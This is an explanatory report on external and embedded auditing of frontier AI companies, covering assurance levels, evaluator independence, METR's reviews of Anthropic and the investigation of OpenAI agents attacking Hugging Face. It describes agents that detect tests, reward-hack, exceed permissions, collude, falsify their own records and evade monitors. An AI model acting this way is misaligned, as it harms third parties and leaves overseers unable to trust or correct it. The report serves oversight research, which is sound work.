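An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model on sale is the one the company tested. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it.

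An AAL-3 auditor could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. An authority that relied on auditors to detect unlicensed runs would therefore need at least AAL-3. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement with each other.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

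Placing evaluators inside the company does not by itself raise an audit's assurance level. A team that spends four months there but sees only selected systems would still provide only about AAL-2 assurance.

### The case against testing only the finished model

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too shallow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that outside evaluators often get too little information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer could offer deep access for a few days and claim to have complied.

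Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators usually saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late to catch problems in internal use, such as a misaligned model corrupting the training of its successor. Tests of the model also can't establish whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of it.

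Even a test of the right checkpoint may mislead, because some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in a test and behave differently in use. Apollo gives this as one reason for wanting white-box access.

Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument against relying on such tests, but it does not show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. Like a licensing authority, they would have had to spot the weakness in time and then persuade someone to act on it. Apollo also had an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

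### What to inspect at each stage

Even evaluators with full access need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also from Apollo Research, focuses on claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' controls. It says the developer should be able to claim that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that staff would detect a model reasoning about it.

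The table extends this approach to the rest of the training pipeline.

| Evidence | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Training data | Did the company exclude the dangerous material it claims to have excluded? Did any test questions get in? |
| Reward signals | Did reinforcement learning reward cheating or deception? |
| Checkpoints | When did a dangerous ability or habit appear, and how soon did the company notice? |
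| Code changes | Did anyone weaken a safeguard, and who approved the change? |
| Cluster and compute records | Do the declared runs account for all the computing? |
| Internal deployment logs | Did a model try to get around its restrictions, and did the monitoring catch it? |
| Incident reports | Was a failure isolated, or did it follow earlier warnings? |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written policy when a deadline is close? |

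Reward signals show why the stage matters. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and scores each attempt by whether the program passes a set of tests. A model that deletes a failing test gets the same score as one that fixes the fault. The finished model might seem honest in conversation, but an evaluator who could read the scoring code and a sample of high-scoring attempts would see that training had rewarded cheating. Testing successive checkpoints would then show whether the cheating had spread to other tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

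Compute records require close attention to small gaps. At the speed assumed in the previous discussion of hidden runs, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips can perform this many operations in 90 days:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

If the company can't account for 5% of this, the gap is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold. The chips may have been idle. Brundage and colleagues note that a gap can mean the company either does not understand its own activities or is misleading the auditor. They consider compute accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take many of the company's figures on trust.

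The nonprofit evaluator METR proposes investigating incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Studying the training conditions connects a failure in use to its possible cause in training, which a company's incident report might leave out.

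The proposals METR published on 14 October 2026 included private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may be less candid with a manager in the room, and they may also fear for their jobs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two employees OpenAI dismissed believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited violations of its rules on sensitive information. Private interviews therefore work best with written rules on what employees may discuss.

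No small team could cover everything in the table at once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. This order is sensible because outside testers are least likely to see problems in internal use.

### Keeping the findings current

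An audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happened, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in a model's behaviour or settings.

Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds. If an auditor cleared a model that had no internet access, the clearance would lapse or drop to a lower level once the company gave the model a web browser. Companies update models so often that reviewing every change would take up all of the auditors' time, but nobody has agreed how large a change should require a new review.

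The auditor's report should state the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations, as well as what the auditor left out or could not see. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record would include its objections where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the board the full report and the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

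METR likewise proposed in October that publication be timely and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed. Without these disclosures, a report of no problems might look reassuring even if the evaluator had never seen the relevant system.

GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Both help only if the board acts on what it is told. The procedure matters more in an emergency, since an evaluator who finds that agents are escaping a test environment can't wait for the next report.

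### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. The bank examiners and NRC inspectors are government employees, which explains most of the differences below.

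| | US bank examiners | US nuclear inspectors | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A regulator, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | The NRC | The AI company chooses the organisation |
| Who pays | Banks, through fees to the OCC | Mainly plant owners, through fees to the NRC | The AI company, or the evaluator from its own funds |
| Rotation | The OCC normally changes the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years | Normally no more than seven years at one site | No common rule |
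| Team size | Dozens at the largest banks | Usually at least two per site, with visiting specialists | About six in the early agreements |
| Power | Examiners can inspect the bank's records, and the regulator can order changes | Inspectors have access equivalent to plant employees', and the NRC can order a shutdown | Whatever the contract allows |

In both older systems, the inspected companies pay much of the cost. But a bank can't replace an examiner it dislikes, because its fees go to the agency, which decides whom to send. Company money is therefore less of a problem than the company's power to choose and dismiss the evaluator. Regular rotation addresses the separate risk that inspectors may grow too close to the people they see every day.

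Team size is harder to compare. Two residents can be enough at a nuclear plant partly because the reactor's design changes slowly and specialists visit to help. An AI company may change its models every week. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs writes that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents.

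More auditors would help but would not be enough. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London while dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had kept its regulator poorly informed about the trades. Even examiners with legal powers have to know which questions to ask, and AI evaluators usually lack those powers and rely on a contract.

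### Dependence on the company

An evaluator who expects to need the company's money or cooperation next year has a reason to soften this year's report. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on this problem, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say that evaluators should control their own reports and that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

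The condition on other business would probably exclude Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A strict rule has a drawback, since large consulting firms can supply staff that small nonprofits lack. Such firms could still work as subcontractors on narrow tasks, under a lead evaluator with no commercial ties to the AI company.

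Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the five or so frontier developers would struggle to stay below either limit, because at least one developer would provide 20% or more of its income. It would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could also take work outside frontier AI. They would let specialists who own shares in a developer help with an audit if they disclosed the shares, but would bar the lead auditor from holding any direct stake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further and rules out equity for evaluators in general.

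An evaluator can also refuse payment. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on the companies, because they can end that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies and explains that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but customers and regulators would find such comparisons useful.

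A shared fund could replace direct payment. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the fund select the assessors as well as pay them. The leading companies would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million, or roughly 0.05% of their capital spending. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even $10 million would probably pay for a year of assessment at AAL-3. A fund would make AI oversight more like bank supervision, but unless a law required participation, a company could stop contributing or refuse its assigned assessor.

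The open letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after a critical report. Standard contracts would help too, because if every developer had to offer evaluators the same access and publication rights, none could choose an evaluator willing to accept less.

### Seeing only a small sample

Evaluators can't read everything a company's AI agents do. If a fraction f of the transcripts show a serious problem and an evaluator reads n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

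1 − (1 − f)^n

If one transcript in 1,000 shows a model trying to disable its monitoring, an evaluator who reads 500 has about a 39% chance of seeing a case. The evaluator would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If the problem appears in one transcript in 100,000, the evaluator would need to read about 300,000 for the same chance, far more than a small team could read.

Automated monitoring can search every transcript, but it may miss behaviour its designers did not anticipate. Evaluators can check it by planting known examples and by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. They need to draw the sample themselves, because they can't reliably generalise from it if the company chooses the transcripts. They also need some assurance that the logs are complete.

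Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, since an employee may know where auditors should look. They also suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists, for example in biology or computer security. The open letter asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Several small teams could examine more than a single team could, as long as somebody checks for gaps between their assignments.

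### Evaluators as a security risk

Each additional person with deep access adds a risk of leaks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

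Observing evaluators and banning them from working elsewhere would both weaken the evaluation. An observer could make private interviews impossible, so any observation should stop when an interview begins. If the ban covered whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on one developer. Applying it to individuals would let an organisation keep separate teams at rival companies, with a barrier between them.

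Companies in other industries already share secrets with outsiders under strict controls. During a merger, a small "clean team" may study confidential documents in a secure room but stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. An AI company could provide on-site terminals or monitored laptops that let evaluators inspect weights and training code without copying them. It could also divide the work so that no outsider saw the whole design. If evaluators had to wait before joining a rival, the secrets would be less valuable by the time they moved, though few people may accept a long wait without pay.

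Evaluators need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which is difficult on equipment the company monitors. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both sides' secrets need protection. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, could run the evaluator's test on the company's model without revealing the test to the company or the model to the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

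Evaluators must also secure their own computers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes restricting most logins to approved devices, limiting which programs can run, and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These controls protect better against outside thieves than against a trusted researcher who leaks a training method from memory.

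Apollo Research suggests that, for the most sensitive material, a third-party evaluator review the details of training and report only its conclusion. A company could then show, without revealing its methods, that training had not rewarded subversion. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so this works only if the company did not choose an evaluator it expected to agree with it. A second evaluator with the same access could check the conclusion, but more people would then know the company's methods.

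## What METR's reviews found with non-public access

METR examined confidential material at several frontier developers before any of them agreed, in the autumn of 2026, to embed its staff. The terms varied between reviews.

| Review | Time | The company's control over publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | About ten weeks | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing | The risk was low |
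| Anthropic's section on automated research (May 2026) | About seven weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Covers February and March 2026 | Each company approved the release of its own non-public evidence | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but not hide a large one |
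| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public, and redacted some details | About 700 agents knowingly went outside their task to attack another company |

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this might happen, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic asked METR to assess the argument and the planned redactions.

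According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it, and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions that their conclusion would depend on.

Developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave a bad intention out of its reasoning instead of dropping it. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider testing the finished model could have read its reasoning but would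 not have known how training had shaped it.

METR wanted to check the other answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute grew between models. Much of the review therefore relies on Anthropic's own statements, and the correction about training shows that a cooperative company can still get an answer wrong.

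The review changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR still thought that a model might act on a bad goal without writing about it, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this if the model recognised them as tests. METR set these concerns aside partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do serious harm, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

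### The survey of 16 employees

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

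METR's next review, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was more critical. The report included a section on automated research, which could be dangerous if a model sped up work on weapons or on its own successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

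METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was that the model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.
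- Five employees had first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. It told METR privately that one of them had never answered the question directly, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16.
- The title and introduction told employees that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates.

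METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of AI research. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that models would automate it first.

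METR agreed with the section's conclusion but found that the section did not adequately support it. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, in months of public use, nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

An authority deciding whether to approve a release would have had the survey, any outside tests, and whatever else Anthropic chose or had to provide, but not those months of public use. METR writes that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information. Its March review has the same limitation, so both reviews are better evidence about a model already in use than about whether outsiders could have cleared it before release.

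Anthropic did not use its power to veto publication, but that power matters because readers of a published review can't tell how many critical ones a company has stopped. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. But the company still decides whether a review happens. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

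### Four companies in one assessment

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered several companies rather than one company's argument about one model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how their staff used them. METR asked whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

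METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Each company received a private report. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* relays METR's account that the companies approved the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the public report. These terms gave METR more freedom over its conclusions than those of Anthropic's review, which included a veto. Readers still could not check all the evidence. They could learn that the companies' monitoring varied in quality, but not which company's was weakest.

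The access helped in two ways that tests of a public model could not. First, companies told METR about undisclosed misconduct by their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report, which also drew on public sources and METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

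Second, the companies gave METR details of their models' architecture, which showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Reading that reasoning was therefore likely to reveal a complicated plot. METR's confidence also depended on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's 2025 correction concerned a similar assurance, so such statements need checking against training records.

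One part of the work came close to an embedded evaluation. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's private notes, and METR judged that with access they would have caught the plan almost immediately. A model of that time would have had to write such a plan where the monitors could read it, so the test found weaknesses but did not show that such models could exploit them.

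### Inside the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the exercises were scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had used only internally.

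OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but the company invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

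The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. To see how complete this set was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

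OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and attributed six more to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimated that these agents had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this estimate reasonably well, since one miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true figure of about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

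The investigation would have missed most of the evidence if it had ended after two days. On their third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier automated search had not detected. These falsifications were obvious small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts also showed the agents' reasoning, which outside testing could not. Hugging Face could see an intruder on its own systems but had no access to that reasoning. The investigators found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no agent alerted anyone.

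### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain 1.3 billion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but caught several errors late. One agent had missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's conduct look more innocent.

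The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, though that model would have needed OpenAI's permission to read the company's confidential transcripts.

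### What OpenAI kept out of reach

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could redact any other non-public information from their public report. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. The investigators state at the front that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust them on this, but such a statement is much better than unmarked cuts.

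OpenAI also commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response. Although the investigators took no payment, they still felt pressure to keep companies cooperative. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

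The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data directly from the company's systems.

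The investigation's agreed dates, 26 June to 13 July, also excluded earlier events. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the shared system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. An evaluator already inside the company might have asked whether the restart was safe, but these investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended and had no mandate to judge the decision.

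OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not verify its claims, including its explanation of the causes. METR wants such investigations to cover training as well, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

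A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, which hosts a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, not the investigators. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and suggested making it compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents. A legal duty would stop the company from choosing the questions and dates. But the transcripts would be just as long, so even an investigator with full legal powers would need more time, more staff and a reliable way to check the AI agents' reading.

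## Anthropic's access agreement with METR

METR negotiated its earlier reviews of Anthropic one at a time, but in September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators a lasting place inside the company. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so safety measures could catch up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading companies, with access much like an employee's, and named METR as a suitable choice. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

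In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express that cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

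A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a company's new method of scoring answers makes its models more capable but also rewards cheating, an evaluator can't explain the danger without revealing something about the method.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. This is consistent with the claim that Anthropic had asked for more control on 5 October, because one of Reuters' sources said that its talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

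No outside standard could settle the dispute. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work or what they may publish.

### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced the agreement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

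Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and argue publicly that the redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. METR had asked for roughly these terms after its reviews earlier in the year.

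Press accounts disagree about METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reported that these would remain off limits. An earlier version of its story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says instead that Anthropic may redact METR's reports in these areas. UA.News says the same. If so, METR could study the material but might not be able to publish it.

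The difference matters for architecture because METR relied on information about it in the Frontier Risk Report to rule out long hidden reasoning. If METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's next model, it will have to take the company's word on that point. If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, readers will have to take METR's word, which is better because METR has less reason to mislead them.

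The other two categories could also hide evidence of risk. Without customer data, METR would struggle to check how well Anthropic catches people who misuse Claude. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, so it might cover parts of a lawyer-led internal inquiry. The agreement would be stronger if Anthropic had to give evaluators the facts of every incident, separate from any legal advice about it.

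### Three tiers of evaluator

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None reported |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

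SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Starting with a small task lets Anthropic learn whether it can trust an evaluator with secrets. But Anthropic decides whether to move an evaluator up a tier after reading its work, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a harsh report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the conditions for moving up and basing them on security and competence. Anthropic can also block a first-tier evaluator's report altogether, so Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control does not yet cover every evaluator.

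Anthropic is also in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

### Faculty and Accenture

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as an embedded evaluator. It named Faculty in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. The planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing, and checks on whether models behave as their developers intend.

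In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. Faculty may therefore begin with less freedom than METR, even though Anthropic announced its partnership with Faculty first. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and that independence and transparency are therefore critical.

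Faculty's commercial position makes that trust harder to earn. Faculty is a business, whereas METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a report that damaged Anthropic could cost Accenture future work worth far more than any evaluation fee. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the open letter objecting to such ties.

### Whether six people are enough

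Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. Drawing on his experience of security audits, he says in Global Security Mag that two auditors in a large organisation make real discoveries in the areas they have time to reach, but their final report implies more assurance than they can give. He would treat METR's first findings as the results of a pilot and watch whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

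Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for hacking incidents, and that automated filters picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine. If six people each worked 2,000 hours a year and spent ten minutes on each transcript, they would need about 128 years to read the 9.2 million.

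The scan found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The six could read about 3,000 transcripts in two weeks, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly have missed all four.

But evaluators can be useful without reading everything. Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents in July after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests in which the model also had internet access, and the missing set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission in August because they were collecting transcripts to share with METR, which had not yet read any of the missing set. This happened before the October agreement, but with a permanent team, staff would prepare material for outside review more often.

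Two other security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag welcomed the agreement. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared ordinary testing to checking a student's homework, and said that embedded evaluators can also see how the student reached the answers. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thinks companies rarely allow such access voluntarily. Their comments support deep access, but neither specialist addresses Krell's point, because using more material takes more people.

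Money is unlikely to be METR's main obstacle to sending more people. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR needs enough people with the right skills, and Anthropic has to let them in.

### The power to end the arrangement

Even a larger team would work at Anthropic only with the company's permission. No US law requires Anthropic to host evaluators, and it chose METR itself. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that developers can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

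METR has some protection against this pressure. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Amodei had also named METR in his essay, so the company would have to explain itself if it sent the team away after a critical report. That may also have given METR more bargaining power in October.

The protection is weaker against small concessions, such as the drafting choices that METR and Redwood Research acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face attack. If an evaluator softens a sentence to keep its access, the public has no way to notice. Giving the agreement a fixed term, and requiring public reasons for ending it early, would reduce this pressure without a new law.

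### METR's first reports after the announcement

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, but all came from work begun under other terms. As of 23 November, its list of publications included nothing that it described as the embedded team's work. The team had then been at Anthropic for less than six weeks.

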